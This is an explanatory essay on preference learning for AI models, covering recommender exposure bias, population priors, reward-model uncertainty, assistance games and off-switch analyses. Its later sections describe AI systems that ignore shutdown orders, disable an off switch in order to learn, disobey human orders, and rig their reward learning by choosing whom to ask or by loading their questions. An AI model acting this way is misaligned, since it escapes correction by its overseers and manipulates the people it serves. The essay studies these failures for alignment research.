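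Varied recommendations may make a user's changing tastes easier to learn. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which a user's next choice depends on the mix of everything she has consumed so far. To observe how she would behave after a very different history, a system would have to change that mix, which takes longer as her history grows. A system that keeps her consumption varied can instead make small changes around an even mix and use her responses to infer how she would choose after other histories. This works only if her tastes follow a fairly simple formula and she always has some chance of picking any item on offer.

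### Ways to break the loop and what they cost

The best-developed remedies correct for exposure, meaning what the system chose to show. They can fix a wrong estimate of someone's present tastes, but if recommendations have already changed those tastes, even a perfect correction will recover the changed tastes, not the original ones.

Random recommendations break the loop because they don't depend on earlier clicks, but a service that recommended only random videos would be of little use. Filling a small share of the slots at random can provide most of the benefit. If a user clicks on half of her usual recommendations and 5% of randomly chosen videos, giving random videos 10 of every 100 slots lowers her expected clicks from 50 to 45.5.

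Thompson sampling explores more selectively. The system draws one plausible set of tastes from its posterior and shows whatever would be best if that set were correct. It therefore sometimes shows kinds of video it knows little about, but almost never those the user has clearly rejected. Both models in Çapan and colleagues' simulations used Thompson sampling, yet the one that didn't account for what was on the screen still overestimated the promoted option. Exploration therefore doesn't help much if the system misinterprets the results. The more accurate model needed more computation because many of its quantities had no exact formula.

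Inverse probability weighting corrects the estimate of a user's tastes by dividing each click by the probability that the system would show that item. In the original example, 45 clicks on comedies divided by 0.9 give 50, and 5 clicks on documentaries divided by 0.1 also give 50. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting could make retrained recommenders more useful while reducing the excess similarity between users. The drawback is that rarely shown items make the estimate noisy. If documentaries had only a 1% chance of appearing, a single accidental click would count as 100 and could greatly change the estimate. If they had no chance of appearing, the weight would be infinite.

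A zero probability is common, since many services don't recommend the same film twice. Krauth and colleagues designed a causal adjustment that handles this. It estimates how a user would rate a film if the service showed it to her regardless of her past behaviour. In their model, earlier ratings influence what the service shows only through its current estimate of her tastes. The service has that estimate, so it can calculate each film's chance of appearing and correct for it. When a film has no chance of appearing in one round, the method uses data from rounds in which it did. This assumes that her opinion of a film stays the same over time and that showing her one film doesn't affect how she rates another in the same round. The method can't estimate her rating of a film that never had a chance of appearing.

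Krauth and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, with highly ranked items ten times as likely to appear as the rest. The average squared error in predicted ratings was 2.001 with no correction, 1.990 when they gave popular items less weight, 1.896 with the best earlier method and 1.818 with theirs, about 9% lower than with no correction. In most of their other tests, a model that learned from randomly chosen items still predicted better than the corrected one, so a service that can tolerate some random recommendations has good reason to keep making them.

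## Priors learned from many people

Correcting for exposure improves what a service learns from a user's clicks, but a new user has none yet. The service can base its first guess about that user's preferences on other people's data. But if those data come from a recommender that amplifies popular items, they will make people seem to like popular items more than they do.

### Estimating the centre and the spread

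A hierarchical model treats each person's preference as a draw from a distribution and estimates its centre and spread from many people. In the layover example, the centre was 60 dollars and the standard deviation was 45. An airline could estimate both by asking each of 100 travellers four times what a nonstop flight would have been worth to them.

Suppose the travellers' average answers have a mean of 60 dollars and a variance of 4,050. Part of that variance is noise. If one traveller's answers typically stray 90 dollars from her true value, the mean of four has an error variance of 90²/4, or 2,025. Subtracting this from 4,050 leaves 2,025 for real differences between travellers, so T is 45². The anchor weight follows:

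w = s / (s + T) = 2,025 / 4,050 = 0.5

Nobody has to decide how far to trust the anchor, because the answers themselves show how much travellers differ.

### What James–Stein estimation guarantees

James–Stein estimation also sets the weight from the data, and its guarantee holds even if the anchor is badly placed. Stanford's *STATS 50 Regression to the mean*, a set of lecture notes, gives the formula for shrinking several estimates towards zero. For any other fixed anchor, the weight is

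w = (m − 2) × s / (sum of squared distances from the m average answers to the anchor)

where m is the number of people. When people's answers lie far from the anchor, the sum is large and the weight small. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same known variance for everyone, and there are at least three people, the expected squared error added up over all of them is lower than with the answers alone. This holds wherever the anchor is, and even if the people have nothing in common. If the anchor is the group's own average, m − 3 replaces m − 2 and the guarantee needs at least four people.

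The table applies the rule to 100 travellers with four answers each. Without an anchor, the typical error is 45 dollars.

| Anchor | Weight set by the data | Typical error | Typical error with w fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The travellers' own average (about 60 dollars) | 0.49 | 32 dollars | 32 dollars |
| 150 dollars | 0.16 | 41 dollars | 55 dollars |
| 1,000 dollars | 0.002 | 45 dollars | 471 dollars |

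The rule gives the 150-dollar anchor a weight of about one sixth, which is the best weight for it, even though nobody told the assistant how far off the anchor was. It gives the absurd 1,000-dollar anchor almost no weight. Giving a bad anchor the right weight reduces the error, but moving the anchor to the travellers' average helps far more.

The guarantee covers the total error, not each person's. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, applied the method to baseball. They started with Roberto Clemente, who had 18 hits in his first 45 at-bats in 1970, and added 17 other players with the same number of at-bats. The estimator pulls every player's estimate towards the group average, because someone who starts the season far ahead has probably been lucky as well as good. This makes the estimate too low for a player who really is exceptional.

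The same happens to a traveller who would pay 195 dollars to avoid a layover. Shrinking her estimate towards the average raises its typical error from 45 dollars to about 70. Shrinking makes the estimate worse for anyone whose true value is more than about 80 dollars from the average. That is roughly 8% of travellers if their values follow a bell curve. With a 150-dollar anchor and a weight of 0.5, the estimate got worse for 61% of travellers.

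### Starting points learned from earlier tasks

Inverse reinforcement learning can also take its prior over reward functions from earlier cases. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations of about 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as walking to a cup or carrying it to the bedroom. They looked for starting weights from which a few training steps on a new task's demonstrations lead to a good reward function, rather than for one reward function that fitted all the tasks reasonably well.

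Allowing only a few training steps keeps the weights near their starting values. In simple models, this is equivalent to using a bell-curve prior centred on those values, with a width that depends partly on the number and size of the steps. For deep networks, the equivalence holds only roughly.

With five demonstrations of a new carrying task, the method succeeded 52.3% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a network that started from random weights and 37.3% for one that had first learned the average of the earlier tasks. On the easier walking tasks, the figures were 90.7%, 87.9% and 83.7%. Starting from the average was worse than starting from random weights, apparently because a good compromise between old tasks can be a poor starting point for learning a new one.

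Before seeing any demonstrations of the new task, the learned prior succeeded on only 6.0% of carrying tasks. In a simpler grid world, learning from scratch matched learning from the prior after about 20 demonstrations, which is consistent with the prior losing influence. The demonstrators were doing different tasks, so the experiment doesn't cover people who want different things from the same task.

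### When one score stands for everybody

An ordinary reward model also learns from many people, but it keeps a single score for each answer and discards the variation between people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what that score represents when people's choices depend on hidden context, which is information missing from the data, such as who is judging. They prove that, if the data cover all pairs of answers equally, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a person prefers an answer to the alternatives. This voting rule ignores how strongly people feel.

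Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that collects feedback on a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose each mention loses one point of value for 80% of users and adds twenty points for the other 20%. Users gain 3.2 points on average, yet 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grant out. A more representative sample would correct the shares, but comparisons still wouldn't record how much the grant matters to those who need it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value from such data, however much there is.

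Averaging also fails when people fall into distinct groups. Suppose half of travellers would pay 10 dollars to avoid a layover and half would pay 110, and one traveller's four answers average 90 dollars. A bell-curve prior centred on 60 gives an estimate of 77 dollars, which matches neither group. A prior with two groups gives her an 81% chance of belonging to the 110-dollar group.

Distributional preference learning restores the spread by giving each answer a range of scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve and

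P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, 84% of people should prefer A. If each variance is 8, only 60% should. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, this spread does not shrink as data accumulate, because it describes disagreement between people or standards.

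Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness judgments alone, 77% with harmlessness judgments alone and 53% with both. The drop revealed the mixture even though the training data didn't include which standard each rater used. But the method can't identify which side of a disagreement a new user is on.

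In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) give each user a hidden code, a list of numbers that summarises her tastes. A network takes a few of her comparisons and produces a distribution over possible codes, and the reward model then scores answers according to the code. During training, a KL penalty keeps this distribution close to a prior that all users share. The penalty has the same form as the one in RLHF, but it constrains the estimate of the person instead of the model's behaviour.

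The researchers tested the method on two simulated users, one who preferred helpful answers and one who preferred honest ones. With GPT-2, a small language model, the method predicted 74.8% of their choices, while an ordinary reward model and the distributional one each predicted about 50%. The gap is large partly because the researchers kept only pairs of answers on which the users disagreed, where a single score can do little better than chance. With four kinds of user, the method's accuracy fell to 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the ordinary model. In a simulated maze, a robot trained on the average of two groups' preferences went to a place that satisfied neither group.

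### Adapting to the next user

Most services get their users one at a time and have to build the prior as they go. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) simulated a tutoring service with 350 students who each asked 24 questions. The system answered each question in two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples, and learned which answer the student preferred. After each session, it updated its estimate of the population's preferences, which became the prior for the next student.

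The system scored between 44 and 48 on three groups of new students, on a scale where showing random pairs scores 0 and always showing the student's two favourite answers scores 100. The same kind of learner scored 27 to 30 when it started afresh with each student. Two methods that learned the population's average but not its spread scored 23 on a group where starting afresh scored 30. One of them beat starting afresh on the other two groups, so an average alone is sometimes useful. Replacing the system's prior with a narrow one that ignored the spread raised its avoidable losses by 9% to 30%.

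The system also checks that the prior predicts earlier students' choices better than learning about each student separately would, and stops using it when it doesn't. In a simulated population with no shared tastes, the full system did about as well as starting afresh with each student. Without the check, avoidable losses were 13% higher than when starting afresh. Like James–Stein estimation, the check protects users on average, but a student with rare tastes may still get a misleading prior because that prior works for most others.

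*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict the judgements of 32 human annotators, who compared chatbot answers and could also say they had no preference. The models saw up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgements before predicting new ones. The best set-up, which included the annotator's spoken explanations, raised accuracy on harmlessness from 48.2% to 58.1%. Averaged over all set-ups, the gains were only 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

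Annotators who often disagreed with the others were harder to predict. When an annotator departed from the majority, the models predicted the answer correctly about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options. The method also did not reliably beat always predicting each annotator's most common answer. Showing the models a few of a person's own judgements therefore did little to stop them from treating unusual people as typical.

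### Group membership and profiles

An assistant with no record of a user might start from the average of her demographic group instead of the whole population. How much this helps depends on how far apart the group averages are, compared with the variation within each group. Suppose two equal groups of travellers average 50 and 70 dollars, while the overall standard deviation is still 45. Knowing a traveller's group then reduces the typical error of the first guess only from 45 dollars to 44.

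Developers often skip even that estimate and simply tell a language model which group to represent. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open models that rated how polite, intimate or offensive various texts were. It compared the spread of each model's ratings with that of real annotators from each group. Without a demographic profile in the prompt, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best.

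Adding a profile improved the match for every group in models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In instruction-tuned models, which people normally use, it improved the match for White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, but worsened it for Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The match fell most for Black annotators on offensiveness, by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1.

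The models seem to have exaggerated or invented group differences. On a 0-to-1 scale, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but giving the instruction-tuned models that profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet telling a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. Such a demographic prompt is closer to self-anchoring than to a population prior, because the model relies on its own dispositions rather than on an estimate made from the group's answers.

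A longer profile doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE-BENCH*, created 3,504 fictional people and conversations about their jobs and hobbies. A model had to infer someone's personality from these conversations and choose a suitable way to help them cope with a distressing event. Models chose the intended strategy 18% to 24% of the time, depending on how they used the conversations, compared with 21% when they saw no conversations. When the researchers added an explicit statement of the person's preference and trained models on such data, accuracy reached 100%.

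The intended strategies came from average links that psychological research has found between personality and coping. Even a perfect score would show that a model had learned those links, not that it could predict what any individual wanted. Jiang and colleagues call such links "weak priors" that should not override a user's own preferences or feedback.

### Compared with self-anchoring

A population prior and a self-anchor of the same weight make people look equally alike, but their errors differ in direction. The 150-dollar assistant errs mostly in favour of nonstop flights, whereas the errors from anchoring on the travellers' average cancel out across the population. If the sample is mostly business travellers, the errors will again favour nonstop flights, but because of whom the airline asked rather than the assistant's reward.

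An airline can check for such a sample by asking a fresh random sample of 200 travellers four times each. Their average answer will usually fall within about 9 dollars of the true average. The airline can also compare errors for business and leisure travellers, and repeat the survey when tastes change. It could test the assistant's 150-dollar value against the same answers, but their average is the better starting estimate.

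These advantages depend on the data coming from people. If a language model simulates the users or labels the comparisons, auditing the prior against more simulated users will not reveal that model's biases. A company can also introduce its own aims by choosing which customers to survey, so an audit needs a sample that the company did not select to suit its product.

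## Keeping the uncertainty explicit and asking

A population prior still leaves a lot of doubt about what any one traveller would pay to avoid a layover. An assistant that keeps this uncertainty explicit can work out when asking her is worth the interruption.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward. Only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and learns from what the person does. If it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

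Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.53 to her and a staple 0.47. If she acted as though the robot weren't there, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.06. The robot would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 47.7. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.06 less, but the robot infers that her preference is weak and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this kind of teaching, because it assumes that people act only for the immediate result.

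In an assistance game, the AI doesn't pursue its own reward, but it can still use that reward as its prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows earlier work in assuming that both players know the prior. This assumption matters for teaching, because a traveller who doesn't know that her assistant starts from 150 dollars can't tell that she needs to correct it.

These games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a later system called AssistanceZero was an effective assistant in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals.

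### What a question is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to work out when a robot has a reason to let a person stop it. The robot can act immediately, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth zero.

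A person who always decides correctly allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting yields U or zero, whichever is larger. A robot that decides alone has to rely on its average estimate of U. The difference is the value of asking:

value of asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The value is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. If those beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

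E[max(U, 0)] = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x, and φ(x) is the curve's height at x. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, this comes to 1.40, so asking is worth about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, asking is worth only about 0.004.

If one unit is 10 dollars, these figures describe the assistant that values avoiding a layover at 150 dollars and is considering a nonstop flight that costs 140 dollars more. The table compares them with the figures for two other beliefs about the same traveller.

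| What the assistant thinks she would pay | Its choice without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| About 150 dollars, standard deviation 20 | Books | 4 dollars |
| About 150 dollars, standard deviation 5 | Books | 4 cents |
| Anything from 40 to 160 dollars | Doesn't book | 1.67 dollars |
| About 60 dollars, standard deviation 45 | Doesn't book | 70 cents |

Suppose an interruption costs her the equivalent of 1 dollar. The assistant in the second row books without asking. If her true value is 60 dollars, she loses 80 dollars, which a question would have prevented. The assistant doesn't account for this because it calculates the value of asking from its own beliefs. The assistant in the first row has the same bad anchor but is less certain, so it asks and avoids the mistake. A self-anchored system that assumes people closely resemble it therefore makes a worse first guess and also loses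 its reason to check it.

Asking is most useful when the decision is close. With the population prior in the last row, asking about a flight that costs 60 dollars extra is worth 18 dollars. The formula includes only the value for the present booking, although her answer can improve later ones too.

Asking is less useful when people sometimes answer wrongly. Suppose the assistant expects the traveller to give the wrong answer a fixed share of the time, whatever is at stake. With a standard deviation of 20 dollars, asking is worthwhile until she is wrong about 22% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 dollars, it stops being worthwhile at 0.4%, so even a slight suspicion that she is careless is enough for the assistant to overrule her. In a related result, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if a person isn't fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch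 working only if it is uncertain about what that person wants.

An AI can be right to overrule someone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Developers also can't make a system safe just by making it as uncertain as possible. An assistant that asked about every flight would be little better than a search engine. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but reduced its value to the person, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

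### Treating the written objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, show how a system can learn from its own objective without assuming that the objective is right. Developers write a reward function with certain situations in mind and check that it works in those situations. The method treats the written reward as evidence about the reward they intended:

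P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ e^(β × intended value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

Here β measures how good the developers are at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over what they intended.

Suppose every nonstop flight in the developers' tests cost less than 90 dollars extra. Any layover penalty above 90 would then have produced the same bookings as the 150 they wrote. The 150 is therefore good evidence that they wanted the assistant to book those flights, but almost no evidence about whether they would want it to book one that costs 140 dollars extra. If the tests included no overnight flights, the rule's score for overnight flights is no evidence of what the developers want.

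One of the paper's approximations treats the written reward as β imaginary demonstrations of the behaviour it produced in testing. This works like the pseudocount in the earlier arithmetic, except that it applies only in situations like those the developers tested.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot crossing a grid to reach a target. The reward was designed using a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the imagined designer had not considered. They counted how often the robot entered lava. A robot that took the written reward literally might drive through it, whereas one using the method took into account that the designer could have meant any score for lava.

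The robot sampled several plausible reward functions and chose the route that did best under the worst of them, because its uncertainty would have made no difference if it had maximised its average estimate. It entered lava less often than the literal robot. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, and when it saw only raw measurements instead of terrain labels. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into the known types of terrain, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

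No human designers took part in the experiment, and the researchers chose the written rewards at random or by hand. The robot's model of the designer also doesn't allow for systematic mistakes, which real developers may well make. The method needs a list of possible rewards that includes one close to what the designer intended, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the system must know which reward functions the designer was choosing among. Planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

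Inverse reward design is the most disciplined way to use an AI's current objective as a starting point, because it weights the objective by how thoroughly the developers tested it. But it estimates what the developers wanted, which may differ from what a particular user wants. For example, a travel company might really have intended to sell more nonstop flights, even if a particular user doesn't want one.

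### Measuring doubt in reward models

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, with no indication of how reliable that score is. A common remedy is to train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. If five models score an answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. A cautious system might subtract the standard deviation from the mean and use −1. If all five score it 2, the standard deviation is zero and the system uses the full 2, even if all five are wrong.

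Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how often models share such errors. They pretrained T5, a small language model, five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, and repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks.

The reward models were about equally accurate on answers like those in their training data, but they disagreed about answers that training or selection had pushed towards high scores. When two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run gave higher scores to each other's top answers, so an ensemble built from one run underestimates uncertainty.

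On a summarisation task, the researchers used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with ordinary summaries. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones and may have shared some of their errors, but ensembles also did better when a separate language model judged the summaries.

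Even an ensemble of reward models from five pretraining runs shared large errors. In the human comparisons for a chatbot, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers did. Training for good summaries doubled their length, while training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. Every reward model scored these changes favorably, so disagreement among the models didn't reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

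An ensemble is likely to miss the value biases that reward models inherit from pretraining, for the same reason. If all five models start from a base that undervalues nonstop flights, they will all give those flights low scores. Comparing models from different families might expose more of these biases, but this experiment varied only the seed. Some developers save money by adding several small scoring parts to one shared network, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes. This probably makes shared errors more common.

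Recent methods try to measure a reward model's uncertainty more accurately. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares them on accuracy and calibration (whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time). *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to output a range of scores for each answer, uses the median as the reward, and gives answers with wide ranges less influence on training. However, calibration depends on the labels, so a model trained on an AI judge's labels is calibrated to the judge rather than to people.

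Most of this work uses uncertainty to penalise or discard doubtful answers, not to ask people about them. Penalising doubtful answers limits the damage from errors but adds no evidence about what people want, so an unusual answer that many users would love remains unrewarded. Sending the most doubtful pairs to human raters would supply that evidence, but a company would have to pay for the labels. A chatbot can also ask its user directly. As with flights, the question is worthwhile if the possible answers would lead to different responses and the difference matters more than the delay.

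### Doubt that leaves out the truth

Suppose the assistant is unsure how much the traveller would pay to avoid a layover, but considers only figures from 120 to 180 dollars. The true figure is 60. The assistant asks about a direct flight that costs 130 dollars extra, she refuses, and it concludes that her figure is between 120 and 130. It then books one for 115 dollars extra without asking, because every figure it still considers is higher than that. She pays 55 dollars more than avoiding the layover is worth to her, even though the assistant updated correctly on her answer and deferred to her once.

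Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a single programming error can have the same effect on shutdown. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the person knows. If a sign error makes the system score the −50 outcome as 54, the risky action looks better in both cases. The system is properly uncertain about the fact and takes the person's orders into account, but no order can change its choice. If she orders it to shut down after it takes the risky action, it ignores that order too.

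In Carey's example, the error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the system can ever gain. A switch that works regardless of the system's calculations gives the person a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But this fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey says a wrong prior can cause the same problems, and argues for safeguards that depend on one small, carefully checked component rather than on the whole model of human values being right.

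Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, ask how closely a robot should follow orders from people who make mistakes. A robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders does better than one that always obeys, provided its model of her is correct. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that serve her best. If its model is wrong, disobeying can do more harm than good.

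Suppose an assistant's model of a traveller's preferences covers price and layovers but not the type of aircraft. A traveller who dreads small planes tells it to book a one-stop flight on a large jet instead of a cheaper nonstop on a small one. No preference the assistant can represent would justify the instruction, so it treats the instruction as a mistake and books the nonstop. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models omitted relevant features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. Developers are therefore safer including too many features than too few.

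They also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its best explanation of that order alone would have led it to do what was ordered. If its model is adequate, this should nearly always be the case. If it often isn't, the robot stays obedient. The test uses a maximum-likelihood estimate, which has no prior, because a robot with a strong prior might disobey its first order even if its list of features is complete.

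*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the broader objection that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has but assume that she has one. Someone whose preferences change with her mood, or who has no preference yet about overnight flights, may not fit any of the candidate functions.

### When the system has learned enough

After 100 answers, the assistant's standard deviation has fallen to about 9 dollars. If it estimates her value at 60 dollars, asking about a flight that costs 40 dollars extra is worth about 4 cents, so it stops asking. She would want it to stop if the estimate is right. The problem of fully updated deference is that the assistant also stops asking when its final estimate is wrong.

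The essay *updated deference* raises a problem for plans to make an AI accept shutdown by keeping it uncertain about its goal. Such an AI might accept shutdown because people know something about the goal that it doesn't. But it would usually do better by avoiding shutdown, learning what they know and then pursuing the goal itself. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a similar limit on their off-switch result. Their robot can learn about U only by letting the person decide. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn and then choose.

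Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem with an AI that is sure people want paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It can resolve all its doubt by asking for their favourite colour, and will then make paperclips in that colour even if they say they don't want any.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the assistance-game papers, replied that an AI could become this certain only if its prior had ruled out everything else people might want. With a reasonable prior, it would keep acting cautiously and asking permission. It would even ask before avoiding shutdown in order to observe, because it couldn't rule out that doing so would cause harm. Russell added that a slightly wrong goal might be good enough, since an AI that achieved 99.9% of what people could have had would probably still leave them much better off than their own efforts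 would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research institute produced the original argument, answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain, and then acts on the average of its remaining beliefs. He expects that average to be far from human values for any learning rule that anyone can currently write down. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

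The results on inverse reinforcement learning favour Yudkowsky on this point. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour can't separate their goals from their mistakes, so some doubt will remain even after the AI has seen all the evidence, and the prior will determine what the AI does about it. Russell's reply is more convincing for a quantity such as how much someone would pay to avoid a layover, because developers can easily include every plausible value and check the estimate against people's answers. They would find it harder to be sure that a list of possible human values is complete. A narrow prior centred on the AI's own objective would be among the worst choices, because it gives little or no probability to most of the ways people might differ from the AI.

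### Influencing the answers

A system that learns its goal while pursuing it may score higher by learning one goal rather than another. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as settling what counts as success. Success as a banker earns 10 points and success as a doctor earns 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the most points asks the mother, and so chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask.

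In a small grid-world version, the agent can also skip the question, and its score is then the average of the two careers' rewards. When both parents would say "doctor", the trained agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. It expected 4.9 points by its own scoring but earned −0.1 by the correct scoring. Such an agent has a reason not to ask, even though it can predict the answer, because the answer would make its goal harder to achieve.

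Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the AI's actions can change which reward function it expects to learn. Ruling this out isn't quite enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program should try to win with whichever side it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is still 50%, so the process isn't riggable, but the program can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier. A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the world determine the right reward function and the AI's actions can only reveal it.

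A travel assistant could influence its evidence through the wording of a question. "Would you rather waste four hours in an airport?" will produce more requests for nonstop flights than a plain list of times and prices. If the assistant gets more reward when it satisfies the preference it has recorded, and nonstop flights are easier to arrange, training may favour the loaded question. Recommenders that shift people's tastes towards content that is easier to supply have a similar incentive, but the assistant only needs to change the traveller's answer, not her preference.

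To fix this, the paper defines the goal by what people would have said if the AI had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid world, that policy was to go straight to the mother, so her answer defined the right career whether or not the agent asked her. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent trained this way went straight to the doctor's square and earned 0.9. For the assistant, the goal would be defined by the answer the traveller would have given to a plainly worded question that the developers fixed in advance. The assistant could still ask a loaded question, but it would gain nothing by treating the reply as her real preference.

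The assistant would have to estimate that hypothetical answer, and the developers would have to define it correctly before they release the system. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. So developers who want to be able to correct their mistakes later have to accept some risk that the system will influence the corrections.
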